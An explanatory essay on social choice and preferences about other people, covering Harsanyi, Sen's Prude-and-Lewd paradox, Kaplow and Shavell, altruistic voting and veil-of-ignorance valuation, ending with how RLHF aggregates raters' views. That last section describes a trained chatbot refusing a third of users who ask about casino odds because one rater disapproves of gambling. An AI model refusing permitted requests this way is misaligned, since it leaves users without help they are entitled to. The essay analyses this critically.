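In 1977, Harsanyi held that social welfare should exclude malicious preferences but count kind ones. Suppose a council can afford one flood wall, which would protect either Nina's house or Omar's and be worth 10 to whoever got it. If all preferences count and Omar has an enemy who gives his welfare a weight of −0.3, protecting Omar produces a total of 7 and protecting Nina produces 10. If Omar has no enemy but Nina has a friend who gives her welfare a weight of 0.3, the totals are 10 for Omar and 13 for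 Nina. Nina wins by 3 in both cases. Harsanyi's rule would exclude the enemy's preference but count the friend's, so Omar could still lose the wall because someone loves Nina.

Harsanyi could say that kindness, unlike malice, fits with goodwill towards everyone. The friend's wish that Nina should be safe does fit with it. But only one of the houses can have the wall, so wishing that Nina gets it also means wishing that Omar goes without. Chang's impartial observer would disregard such a wish because it rests on unequal concern, and Harsanyi himself describes personal preferences as involving the same unequal concern.

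Ng treats kindness and malice alike, counting either only if it affects the happiness of the person who feels it. This seems right for mere wishes, and it is a reason to prefer Harsanyi's later rule to his earlier one.

Treating them differently is easier to justify when the friend or the enemy would suffer. Nina's friend will grieve if her house floods, and Omar's enemy may be bitterly disappointed if neither her house nor Omar's does. Most people would take the grief more seriously, even if both were equally painful. A planner can defend this by saying that the friend suffers because of a real loss to someone, while the enemy suffers only because someone has escaped one. Pain alone does not justify the distinction, so the planner is again relying on a judgement about which feelings give other people a reason to act.

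### Letting everyone correct everyone else

Each of these filters needs somebody to decide which preferences to exclude. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, consider a society whose members disagree about this. People may refuse to have their preferences combined with ones they think are wrong, whether because those preferences harm them or others, are inefficient or are morally unacceptable. They may still be willing to compromise with fellow citizens who agree that the preferences are wrong but think society should accept them.

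Segal and Zhou propose two methods for combining members' views of how everyone's preferences should be corrected. In the first, each person combines everyone's preferences, as they would correct them, into a view of what is best for society, and society then combines those views. In the second, society first combines the different corrections of each person's preferences into a single version for that person, and then combines those versions.

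The order can matter. Suppose Pia and Quinn each get 6 units of utility from a policy, but each believes that 4 of the other's units come from spite and should not count.

| | Pia's corrected utility | Quinn's corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| In Pia's view | 6 | 2 |
| In Quinn's view | 2 | 6 |

Suppose Pia and Quinn agree that the original policy gives one of them a utility of 6 and the other 2, but disagree about who gets which. They also agree that an alternative policy would give each of them 3. If society averages people's opinions and judges a policy by its effect on whoever is worse off, the result depends on which step comes first. If it first finds the worse-off person's utility in each opinion, the original policy gives 2 both times, so the alternative is better. If it first averages the opinions, the original policy gives each person 4, so the original is better. If society instead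 adds up all the utilities in both opinions, the original policy wins by 16 to 12 in either order.

Segal and Zhou show that if the two methods give the same ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities. These functions can change the utilities before they are added. Taking the square root of each utility, for example, would give more weight to gains for people who have little. The result therefore supports adding over a rule that depends only on the worst off, but it does not determine which corrections people should make.

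That is a serious limitation in a country like the one Williams describes. If there are 2,000 bigots for every member of the minority, and only the minority thinks that the bigots' relief should not count, a simple average of everyone's opinions would reduce the weight given to that relief by about 0.05 per cent. The bigots might also decide that the minority's wish to stay needs correcting. Without some limit on the corrections people can make, this procedure would protect the minority only if a large part of the majority already believed that prejudice should not count.

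## How excluding preferences can override what everyone wants

A filter on preferences can protect a minority from a hostile majority, but it can also block something that everyone wants. Suppose a mother could give up 10 units of private utility to help her adult son, who would gain 8. She weights his welfare 1.5 times as heavily as her own, and he cares only about himself.

| | Mother | Son | Total |
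|---|---|---|---|
| Change in private utility | −10 | 8 | −2 |
| Change in social utility | −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2 | 8 | 10 |

Both of them want her to make the gift, but a planner who adds up private utilities has to count it as a loss of 2.

In general, suppose a gift costs the giver c and the recipient gains g. A giver who gives the recipient's welfare a weight of a wants to make the gift if ag is greater than c, while the private total falls if c is greater than g. The planner would therefore disagree with this family at any cost between 8 and 12. With a single giver, this can happen only if the weight is above 1. But if there are several givers, they need much less devotion. If two parents each gave their son a weight of 0.75 and each gave up 5, each would gain 0.75 × 8 − 5 = 1 in social utility, leaving aside any concern for each other. All three would want the gift, and the private total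 would again fall by 2. (Bergstrom's theorem about which direction to move doesn't cover these families, because a starting point isn't distributionally efficient if such a gift is still available.)

A planner is unlikely to forbid the gift but might tax it. Bierbrauer's *Harry Potter and the Welfare of the Willfully Blinded* describes two results about inheritance. Farhi and Werning find that governments should subsidise bequests, because a bequest benefits both the parent and the child. Piketty and Saez assume that parents' altruism varies unpredictably from one generation to the next, and find that governments should tax bequests to help children who inherit little. Neither conclusion would hold if the analyst left out parents' altruism.

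### Prude, Lewd and one book

The conflict arises even without adding up utilities. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that some choices should be left to the individual, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly. If you prefer your back, society should rank that outcome higher, however many other people disagree. Sen assumes only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

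In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel with explicit sex scenes. Prude thinks nobody should read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second choice | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
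| Third choice | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man decides about his own reading, society must rank Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, because the only difference is what Lewd reads and he prefers to read it. Similarly, it must rank nobody reading the book above Prude reading it, because Prude prefers not to read it. But both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle society must rank Prude reading it above Lewd reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, and whichever outcome society chooses, it ranks another one higher. Sen proved that no rule can respect both the Pareto principle and this small amount of liberty for every set of preferences people might have.

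The circle disappears if society counts only what each man wants for himself. Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it. Both get their wish if Lewd reads it, only Prude does if nobody reads it, and neither does if Prude reads it. Society can rank the outcomes in that order without contradiction. But it then ranks Lewd reading the book above Prude reading it, although both men prefer the reverse.

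Chang notes that this conflict with the Pareto principle would also disappear if the principle itself covered only personal preferences. Prude and Lewd would then count as unanimously in favour of Lewd reading the book, though neither would recognise this as what he wants.

Another way to avoid the paradox is to assume that people don't have meddlesome preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* calls restrictions on the range of possible preferences a standard escape route. The assumption overrides nobody, but it leaves open what to do when people do have meddlesome preferences, as Prude and Lewd do.

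Excluding Prude's disapproval may not override what he wants, if he would want society to ignore it. Bierbrauer imagines a liberal prude who is annoyed by what other people read but doesn't want his annoyance to justify interfering with them. An illiberal prude might want his annoyance to count. A rule that excludes such preferences ignores the annoyance of both, but only the illiberal prude has reason to complain.

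### Trading rights

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold universally, and that society should sometimes refuse a change that everyone wants if they want it for illiberal reasons. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further, arguing that people's rights come first and that any social ranking applies only to the choices those rights leave open.

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Prude and Lewd could then sign a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Chang defends this solution. Liberals usually value the freedom to make contracts, and stopping these two from making one would protect them only from their own preferences.

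Sen objected that Lewd might have no way to make sure Prude really read the book. Chang replies that this makes the bargain hard to carry out, but doesn't show that it would be a bad one.

Sen also complained that whenever personal rights conflict with the Pareto principle, Gibbard sacrifices the rights. Chang answers that each man's meddlesome preference outweighs only his own personal one. Prude cares more about keeping the book from Lewd than about not reading it himself. In Dworkin's medicine example, by contrast, other people's contempt outweighs the patient's need. This difference matters because the patient has a complaint against those people, while Prude has no such complaint.

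Sen's other reply was that Lewd might refuse to sign because he believes people should read what they like. Sen thought both men might still be happier if they made the trade, in which case refusing it would violate a Pareto principle based on happiness. Chang is not much worried by this, because if Lewd would rather keep to his principles than be happier, a planner who respects him has no reason to press the extra happiness on him.

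### Kaplow and Shavell's general claim

Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict Between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, argue that the problem extends far beyond liberty. They define a principle of fairness as one that gives weight to anything other than a policy's effects on each person's wellbeing. They argue that any such principle, unless it concerns only the distribution of income, will sometimes favour a law that makes everyone worse off. They measure wellbeing by all of a person's preferences, so their argument also applies to a rule that leaves out malicious preferences or counts only private utility.

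For their simplest argument in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) imagine drivers who are all in the same position. They are equally likely to injure someone or be injured, and they face the same costs of avoiding accidents. If a principle of fairness favours a law that produces less total wellbeing than another, every driver is worse off under that law, because they all share the loss equally.

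Their second argument doesn't require people to be alike. They compare two legal systems that leave everyone equally well off, but only one makes wrongdoers compensate their victims. If fairness matters at all, the one with compensation is better. Now suppose the other system costs slightly less to run, and the saving gives everyone an extra penny. Everyone then prefers the system without compensation. But a penny is too little to outweigh a large difference in fairness, so a believer in fairness still has to choose the system that everyone likes less.

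The same argument works against laundering. In Sen's torture example, redistribution and torture both gave the poorer person 7 and the richer person 8, but laundering cut the total for torture from 15 to 12. Suppose a small saving in the torture case gives each person another 0.01. Their full utilities are then 7.01 and 8.01, so both prefer torture to redistribution. Even the victim minds torture slightly less than losing his wealth. But the laundered total for torture is only 12.02, so the planner chooses redistribution against the wishes of both.

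*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2004) restates the theorem behind this argument. The theorem assumes that the measure of social welfare is continuous in at least one good, so a small enough change in the amount of that good changes social welfare only slightly. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must judge policies by people's utilities alone. If they are right, a planner can't use the principle to defend the mother's gift without also counting the satisfaction that bigots would get from expelling a minority.

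### Unanimity first, fairness second

Chang accepts the proof but rejects the conclusion. In his view, principles of fairness are for settling conflicts between people, and there is no conflict when everyone prefers the same outcome. He would give everyone a right to the fairest available outcome, and let them waive it when they all prefer something else.

The planner first finds the outcome that is best by some standard of fairness, such as the satisfaction of personal preferences. The planner chooses that outcome unless there is an available alternative that everyone prefers to it. If there is, the planner considers only the alternatives that everyone prefers, picks the fairest of those, and checks again.

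For the mother and son, the fairest outcome by private utility is that no gift is made. They both prefer the gift, so it goes ahead. For Prude and Lewd, the fairest outcome is that Lewd reads the book, but they both prefer that Prude read it, so Prude reads it. In Williams's country, the fairest outcome is that the minority stays. Its members would never agree to leave, so they stay, however many bigots there are.

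Chang shows how fairness still matters after people waive a right. Suppose that society also has to divide a fixed amount of money between Prude and Lewd, who would benefit equally from it, and that Lewd dislikes Prude. A utilitarian who counted every preference would give Lewd more than half, because he enjoys seeing Prude have less. Chang's procedure has Prude read the book, as both want, but still divides the money equally, because Lewd's malice can't reduce Prude's share without Prude's agreement.

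The procedure also allows torture in the example with the extra 0.01, because the victim prefers it to losing his wealth. Chang quotes Richard Posner's similar suggestion that a sadist should have to buy his victims' consent. Anyone who thinks people shouldn't be able to sell their right not to be tortured has to accept some exceptions to the Pareto principle, as Sen did.

### What Chang gives up

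Chang admits that his procedure violates two conditions that a utilitarian sum satisfies, one of which is continuity. If two outcomes are equally good for everyone, his procedure ranks the fairer one higher. But if everyone gets a penny more in the less fair outcome, that one ranks higher instead. Kaplow and Shavell object that any amount of unfairness then matters less than giving each person a billionth of a cent. They doubt that anyone who took fairness seriously could accept this.

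Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replies that such a tiny gain prevails only when everyone agrees to give up the fairer outcome. If even one person would lose, the fairer outcome prevails. Chang also points out that continuity would rule out some theories that consider only utility, such as the one that ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person and breaks ties by that of the next worst-off. He seems right not to insist on continuity, because his procedure depends on whether everyone agrees, not on how much they gain.

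Kaplow and Shavell also find it odd that a penny can change which principle applies. Suppose that a new law benefits everyone, but one man gains only a penny. Under Chang's procedure, the law should pass without any inquiry into why people want it. If the man loses a penny instead, people's motives matter. Chang answers that in the second case, the man may be made worse off to satisfy other people's preferences about him, so he has something to object to even though the loss is small.

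The other condition is independence, which says that the ranking of two outcomes shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the book is in a language Lewd can't read. Then either Prude reads it or nobody does, and Prude has the right to decide, so nobody reads it. But if Lewd finds a dictionary, he can read the book too. The fairest outcome is now that Lewd reads it, but both men would prefer that Prude read it, so Prude does. Prude reading the book now ranks above nobody reading it, although neither man has changed his mind about those two outcomes.

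Kaplow and Shavell call violations of independence absurd. Chang thinks they follow naturally from letting people waive their rights, since whether Prude should give up his right depends on what Lewd will do with his own. Bargaining does work that way, but the dictionary leaves Prude worse off than before by giving Lewd something to bargain with. The procedure is therefore more convincing as an account of what people may agree to than as a measure of which outcome is best.

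Chang concludes that Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies only to theories that satisfy both conditions for every set of preferences people might have. A planner can therefore ignore malice when people disagree and still respect what they all want, though the resulting ranking is less tidy.

### Who has to agree

Unanimity is very rare in a large society. Chang expects almost any departure from the fairest outcome to have at least one opponent, even if it is only someone who believes in the standard of fairness itself. He therefore thinks governments can usually apply that standard directly.

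Suppose a neighbour thinks that parents shouldn't support their adult children. The gift would then no longer have unanimous support, so a planner who fell back on private utilities when people disagreed would reject it because of the neighbour's disapproval.

Chang suggests a looser test to meet such objections. A change could go ahead if everyone who would lose, judged only by their personal preferences, still favours it, and if it increases total utility with all preferences about other people included. The mother is the only one who would lose, and she favours the gift. The gift also raises total utility by 10, so it passes. But if 12 neighbours each disliked it by 1 unit, the gift would lower total utility by 2 and fail the test.

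The second part of the test therefore gives meddlers back some of their power. Chang includes it partly because a series of changes might otherwise lead back to where it began. That is a real risk when many people trade rights, but it hardly applies to a single gift between two people. The mother's consent should be enough for the gift, since the neighbours give up nothing of their own.

The Pareto principle should therefore cover everything people want, including what they want out of love, duty or even spite. If it covered only private utility, a planner could reject the mother's gift and claim to follow the principle. If it covered only happiness, a planner could push Lewd into a bargain he refuses on principle. Dworkin's reasons for excluding external preferences don't apply when everyone agrees, because nobody loses out through other people's low opinion of them.

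People can also agree by mistake. The mother may be paying for a course that she wrongly believes will get her son a job. Chang points out that if the principle covered the preferences people would have with full information, it could justify forbidding a bargain that both sides want, or forcing one on people who don't want it. It is usually better to tell the mother the truth about the course and let her decide.

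Even when people make an informed agreement, their own lives may not go better for it. The neighbours who supported an overpriced safety plan for each other's sake would each be privately worse off under it. If they understand this and still want the plan, a planner has no good reason to stop them, but shouldn't count it as a private gain. If one of them objects, the others can go ahead without him, but their concern for his safety doesn't justify making him pay.

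## How an altruist's own interests can go uncounted

The mother who helped her adult son lost 10 units of private utility. A planner who treated her choice as proof that she had gained would not count this loss. Judging people's own good by their choices can therefore give too little weight to those who care about others, while counting that concern can give too much weight to the people they care about.

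Suppose five people are voting on whether to build a swimming pool or a park. Voters 1, 2 and 3 would use only the pool, voters 4 and 5 would use only the park, and everyone would gain the same amount from the one they used. Voters 1 and 2 vote for the park out of kindness to voters 4 and 5.

| Voter | Better off with | Votes for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool | Park |
| 2 | Pool | Park |
| 3 | Pool | Pool |
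| 4 | Park | Park |
| 5 | Park | Park |
| Result | Pool, 3 to 2 | Park, 4 to 1 |

A council that takes each vote as a sign of what is good for the voter will conclude that the park benefits four people. It will count the interests of voters 4 and 5 twice, through their own votes and those of voters 1 and 2, and leave out what voters 1 and 2 would have gained from the pool. Yet according to *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, social choice theory typically assumes that each person expresses narrowly self-interested preferences.

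In one respect, a vote treats altruists worse than a sum of social utilities does. Suppose that each gain is worth 1, and that voters 1 and 2 each give the welfare of voters 4 and 5 a weight of 0.6. Voters 1 and 2 then each value the park at 1.2 and the pool at 1, so they vote for the park. The park also wins if the council adds up social utilities, by 4.4 to 3, but the 3 includes what voters 1 and 2 would gain from the pool. A vote leaves those gains out whenever the voters' concern for others outweighs them, even slightly.

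Voters 1 and 2 got the result they voted for, so they have little to complain about. Voter 3 lost the pool without agreeing to give it up. Swimmers will keep losing such votes if they are generally more generous than people who prefer parks, and the council may conclude that few people want to swim.

The same mistake can happen without a vote. In a survey of what people eat, a grandmother who always takes the smallest portion so the children can have more will seem to need very little food. A relief programme that based its rations on the survey would give her less.

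Voters 1 and 2 would have chosen the pool if they had wanted to do the most good for all five people. But if voter 1 modestly leaves herself out, she sees two people who would use the pool and two who would use the park, so a little extra sympathy for the park users is enough to make her vote for the park. Voter 2 sees the same tie if he leaves himself out. And if voter 1 hears voter 2 praising the park and assumes he wants it for himself, she will think three of the other four would be better off with the park.

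### Wolff's mixed-motivation problem

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described a related problem in a 1994 article, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises. Some people vote for what is best for themselves, and others for what they think is best for everyone. In Wolff's example, option A is in the interests of 40 per cent of voters and option B in the interests of the other 60 per cent. In both groups, 80 per cent believe B is for the common good and 20 per cent believe A is.

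| | Believe A is for the common good | Believe B is for the common good |
|---|---|---|
| A is in their interests | 8% | 32% |
| B is in their interests | 12% | 48% |

Suppose that everyone in the top row votes for their own interests and everyone in the bottom row votes for what they believe is the common good. A wins with 8 + 32 + 12 = 52 per cent of the vote, although it benefits a minority and only a fifth of voters think it is best for everyone. Wolff concludes that a democratic vote may reveal neither the majority's interests nor the common good.

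Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, replies that the trouble comes from mistaken beliefs, not mixed motives. Suppose there are two options, everyone has the same amount at stake, and the common good is whatever benefits the majority. If everyone votes for their own interests, the better option wins. Now suppose some people vote for the common good instead and judge it correctly. Those among them who would benefit from the better option still vote for it, and the others switch their votes to it. The better option loses no votes, so it wins with any mixture of the two motives.

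She also shows that mistakes can cause the problem even if everyone votes for their own interests. If a fifth of the people who would benefit from B wrongly think A would be better for them, A again wins with 52 per cent.

Mixed motives are part of Wolff's problem, although Berndt Rasmussen concludes that they have nothing to do with it. Given the voters' beliefs in Wolff's example, B would win by 60 to 40 if everyone voted for their own interests, and by 80 to 20 if everyone voted for the common good. The voters' mistakes change the result only because 32 per cent of them think B is best for everyone but vote for A out of self-interest.

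The pool example does not require any voter to be mistaken. Berndt Rasmussen's proof does not cover it, because voters 1 and 2 vote for the good of two particular people rather than for their own interest or the common good. She accepts that such votes can lead to the worse result, even under a rule that gives people more votes when they have more at stake.

For example, suppose that one site for a clinic would be worth 10 to a disabled woman, and another would be worth 1 to each of six neighbours. If people get votes in proportion to their stakes, she has ten votes and the neighbours have six in total, so she can secure the site that does the most good. If she selflessly votes for the neighbours' site, it wins by 16 to 0 and the total gain is 6 instead of 10. The extra votes meant to protect her make the result look even more decisive. But the decision is unanimous, so she is like the mother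 who makes a gift, and nobody is in voter 3's position.

Real voters have other motives too. Meya, Poutvaara and Schwager distinguish expressive voting, in which people get something out of the vote itself, from voting for one's own financial interests and voting out of concern for others. Voting kindly costs little in a large election because one vote is unlikely to decide the result. If a pool would be worth £500 to a woman and her vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, voting for the park instead costs her an expected 5 pence. If the decision were hers alone, she might choose the pool.

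In *Voter Motivation*, Lovett (2022) reviews evidence that Americans often vote for candidates who share their race, religion or party, partly to raise their own group's status above that of others. He also warns against assuming that people who vote based on the national economy rather than their own finances are being altruistic. They may expect to do well when the country does.

### When concern for everyone helps

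Concern for others can also make votes a better guide to welfare. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) describes an election with 100 voters. Half would get 1 unit of utility from option a and nothing from b, while the other half would get 100 units from b and nothing from a. If everyone votes selfishly, the result is a tie. If a wins the tie-break, total utility is 50, whereas b would have produced 5,000.

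Flanigan and colleagues then suppose that voters are public-spirited, so that each values an option at

(1 − γ) × (their own utility) + γ × (everyone's average utility),

where γ is between 0 and 1. A supporter of a now values it at 1 − 0.5γ and values b at 50γ. If γ is more than about 0.02, all 50 of these supporters switch and b wins unanimously.

Flanigan and colleagues prove that if every voter has at least some public spirit, certain voting rules limit how much worse the winner can be than the best option, and the limit does not grow with the number of options. Without public spirit, no rule that picks the winner from people's rankings alone, without using chance, can guarantee any limit.

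More public spirit can also make an election's result worse, though. Suppose nine people choose between three options and the one with the most votes wins. Four vote for the option with the lowest total welfare and five for a better one. If two of the five become more public-spirited and switch to a third option that is better still, the worst option wins with four votes against three and two. Flanigan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible under any voting rule, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator or can reject an option that everyone ranks first.

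They distinguish public spirit from altruism towards particular people or groups. The distinction matters in the pool vote, because voters 1 and 2 would vote for the pool no matter how public-spirited they were, as it is better both for them and on average.

### Asking voters a different question

The council could tell everyone to vote only for their own interests. If people complied, the pool would win, but nobody can check their motives, and some people think it is wrong to vote selfishly. Even if everyone complied, the votes wouldn't show how much anyone had at stake. The council could at least ask about that in a survey.

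Alternatively, the council could ask everyone to vote for the common good. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, showed that this can work very well. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong just as often. Their errors may also not be independent, since people who read the same newspaper may make the same mistakes. And voters 1 and 2 would have to remember to count their own interests as part of the common good.

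A public discussion before the vote might help. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* argues that deliberation should clarify people's conflicting interests as well as help them find a common good, partly because groups can stand by decisions longer when they understand the interests involved. A discussion could reveal that three people would use the pool. But people who vote against their own interests out of generosity may also be too polite to mention those interests.

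The council could also ask everyone which option would be better for them, and separately which one the town should choose. Answers to the first question would favour the pool by 3 to 2, and answers to the second would favour the park by 4 to 1, so the council would know that they differed. It could then let voters 1 and 2 withdraw their own claims without adding them to the other side. The park would still win, by 2 to 1, but voter 3 would have less reason to complain, because the council would have counted each of her opponents only once.

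In a larger group, this can change the result. Suppose two more people would use the pool and vote for it. The pool would then benefit five people and the park two, but the park would win the vote by 4 to 3. If voters 1 and 2 withdrew their claims instead of voting for the park, the pool would win by 3 to 2.

### Willingness to pay behind a veil of ignorance

Beeson and colleagues want to include people's concern for others without letting respondents' own positions in society affect their answers. They therefore put each respondent behind a veil of ignorance, in the place of Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who doesn't know which of N positions they will occupy.

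Bₚ is the private benefit to the person in position p, tₚ is that person's share of the taxes that pay for the project, and C is the project's total cost. Everyone else gives that person's benefit a weight of aₚ and that person's money a weight of bₚ. Beeson and colleagues compare three measures of what people would pay.

The private measure is each person's own benefit, Bₚ. The social measure includes concern for others. It starts from the total cost at which the person's social utility would be the same with or without the project,

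Cₚ = (Bₚ + Σ a_q B_q) / (tₚ + Σ b_q t_q),

where the sums run over everyone else. The person's willingness to pay is their share of this cost, tₚCₚ.

For the citizen measure, respondents consider their average social utility across all the positions. The highest total cost they would accept is

C* = Σ (1 + (N − 1)aₚ)Bₚ / Σ (1 + (N − 1)bₚ)tₚ,

which is the break-even formula for public safety with weights that can differ between positions. Each respondent's willingness to pay is C*/N. The answers therefore add up to C*, whereas Nyborg's citizens might each state the whole benefit.

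The social measure gives more weight to people who pay more tax, which Beeson and colleagues call "one pound, one vote". In their example with benefits of £300, £200 and £100, the poorest person gains most and would accept a total cost of £1,000, while the richest would accept £333. The social measure multiplies each person's limit by their share of tax, which is 20 per cent for the poorest and 50 per cent for the richest, so the richest person's limit gets two and a half times the weight of the poorest's. The citizen measure gives everyone's limit the same weight.

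To test the measures, Beeson and colleagues set a project's cost equal to the total that people would pay for it. They keep the tax shares fixed, add up everyone's changes in social utility, and check whether the sum is zero. The citizen measure always passes because it is defined by the cost at which average social utility stays the same, and the average change is zero exactly when the sum is. Passing is therefore a reason to use the measure only for someone who already wants to add up social utilities.

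Their simulations use four projects, each with private benefits of £600, and three people with different incomes. The projects differ in who benefits most and in how the taxes are divided. The table gives the total willingness to pay when people's concern for others has a weight of 0.2.

| What people care about, besides themselves | Private | Social | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's benefits and money | £600 | £558 to £602 | £600 |
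| Everyone's benefits but not their money | £600 | £840 | £840 |
| Everyone's money but not their benefits | £600 | £386 to £442 | £429 |
| The poorest person's benefits and money | £600 | £550 to £678 | £565 to £667 |

In the first row, the citizen measure gives the same total as the private one, as Bergstrom's result would suggest. In the last row, the poorest person's gains and losses get a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, and everyone else's get 1. The veil stops respondents from favouring themselves, but a position that other people favour still gets extra weight.

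The citizen measure does not correctly identify potential Pareto improvements in the usual sense, where people can share the cost in any way, although Beeson and colleagues say it does. One project in the last row gives the three people benefits of £100, £200 and £300, from poorest to richest, and divides the cost equally. The citizen total is £565, so the project fails the test if it costs £590. But if the three people paid £97, £197 and £296, they would all gain.

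Another project gives the largest benefit to the poorest person and taxes people in proportion to income. Its citizen total is £667, so it passes at a cost of £650. The private benefits are only £600, so somebody has to lose privately. The poorest person, who cares only about their own position in this example, will approve only if they gain. The other two would then have to cover the £50 shortfall and pay for that gain, but together they value each extra pound for the poorest at only 40 pence, so no way of sharing the cost could please all three.

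Whether the swimming pool would win behind the veil depends on why voters 1 and 2 were kind. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, Beeson's thesis developing the method, describes the method as removing altruism towards particular individuals while keeping people's views about distributive justice. If voters 1 and 2 are simply friends of voters 4 and 5, they won't know behind the veil which option would help their friends, so they will have no reason to favour the park.

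But suppose all five people sympathise with whoever lives near the proposed park, because it is a poor area. If each person gives each of the two residents there a weight of 0.2, each resident's position has a total weight of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The park then wins behind the veil by 3.6 to 3. In an ordinary vote, the three swimmers would value the park at 0.4 and the pool at 1, so they would vote for the pool. Sympathy too weak to change anyone's vote can therefore reverse the result behind the veil.

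Beeson and colleagues also assume that everyone gives each position the same weight. This excludes the original pool vote, in which some people are kind and others are not. Suppose a project costing £225 would be worth £200 to a kind woman and nothing to a selfish man, and they would split the cost equally. She gives other people's benefits a weight of 0.5 and ignores what they pay. Behind the veil, he would accept a total cost of £200 and she would accept £300. Each states half of their limit, so together they would pay £250 and the project goes ahead. But he loses £112.50 and she gains only £87.50, so it fails Beeson and colleagues' own test. Her limit is higher because she would still care about the person who benefited if she were in the man's position, whereas he doesn't care about her.

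Two laboratory experiments in the thesis support some of the model's predictions. In one, the way the group shared the cost affected how much people would pay when they knew their positions, but not when they were behind the veil. In the other, on group insurance, pure altruism best explained people's choices when they knew their positions. Behind the veil, their choices could not distinguish altruism from self-interest, because the model predicts the same choices for both.

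An experimenter can hide people's positions from them until they have answered, but in an ordinary survey voter 1 already knows that she swims and has to imagine that she might not. She also has to know what the pool and the park would be worth to everyone else. To tell her, the council would first have to find out how much each person would gain, including voters 1 and 2, who may be reluctant to say. If people care equally about everyone and respect one another's priorities, their answers behind the veil will add up to the private total that the council already has.

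## What an AI system should do with preferences about other people

A council can ask people separately about their own lives and about the town, but companies that train chatbots usually just ask people which of two answers to the same request is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the company uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like a new answer. It then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when raters disagree, this procedure combines their conflicting preferences into one and obscures how it does so.

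Suppose a user asks a chatbot which casino games have the best odds, and three raters compare a full answer with a polite refusal. Gina gambles and would find the full answer useful. Leo doesn't gamble, but he thinks the answer would save the user money. Martha thinks chatbots shouldn't help anyone gamble. The company will record two votes for the full answer and one for the refusal, but not the raters' reasons.

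Gina's vote expresses a private preference, Martha's expresses a preference about other people, and Leo's is mainly an estimate, possibly mistaken, of what would help the user. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors in estimating a common truth. This suits votes like Leo's, because such errors may cancel out in a large group, but averaging can't show whether Martha is right about gambling.

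Companies usually collect these ratings from paid annotators, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes, and annotators often judge requests they would never make themselves. If a company kept only the private part of their ratings, it might have very little left. It would do better to collect ratings from people who make such requests.

The comparisons also leave out the conditions people attach to their views. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) gives examples such as "if requested" and "age-appropriate", which a choice between two answers can't express. A parent who wants to keep gambling advice only from children would look the same in the data as Martha.

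With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model would rank answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Marking an answer down has the same effect on its score whether raters do so because they find it useless or because they think others shouldn't have it.

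*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result under simplifying assumptions. On average, the trained system has the same effect as one that picks a rater at random for each request and makes that rater's choice. If Gina, Leo and Martha were typical, the chatbot would refuse a third of the people who asked about casino odds.

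### Whose welfare the ratings measure

Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each rater's choices as a guide to that rater's own utility, and they judge a system by the total utility across raters. They use data about kidney transplants, charitable food deliveries, trolley problems and chatbot answers to test several ways of combining preferences.

The utilities in the kidney data are those of the people who chose between patients, so the patients' own welfare affects the total only if the choosers care about it. If most choosers would rather give a kidney to someone who doesn't drink, a system that follows their preference would raise total utility by this measure, even if the drinkers needed the kidneys more. Dworkin's example of scarce medicine raises the same problem with a stronger prejudice.

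One method they test maximises total utility without letting anyone fall below a floor, such as the utility they would get if the system chose at random. The floor has the same effect as raising a person's ordinary weight in the total from wₙ to wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. With data from 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers, the method removed the worst losses but lowered average utility. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

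A floor sensibly protects people who would lose something in their own lives. But this one would also protect Martha from the "harm" of other people getting gambling advice, and the more the system went against her views, the more likely it would be to give them extra weight. A designer who wants to exclude such preferences has to do so before applying the floor.

### Russell's robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes people's own wellbeing from their concern for others. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. These preferences cover everything a person cares about. He suggests that a machine serving several people could maximise the sum of their utilities.

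Russell's example also has an Alice and a Bob, served by a robot called Robbie. As before, each person's utility is their own wellbeing (w) plus some multiple (C) of the other's. Robbie maximises the sum of the two utilities, so if Alice is selfish and Bob gives her wellbeing half the weight of his own, hers counts one and a half times as much as his.

Russell acknowledges that this may seem unfair to Bob. He replies that Bob would be at peace with the outcome and would resist any attempt to move resources from Alice to him, because he cares about her. This is easier to believe if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

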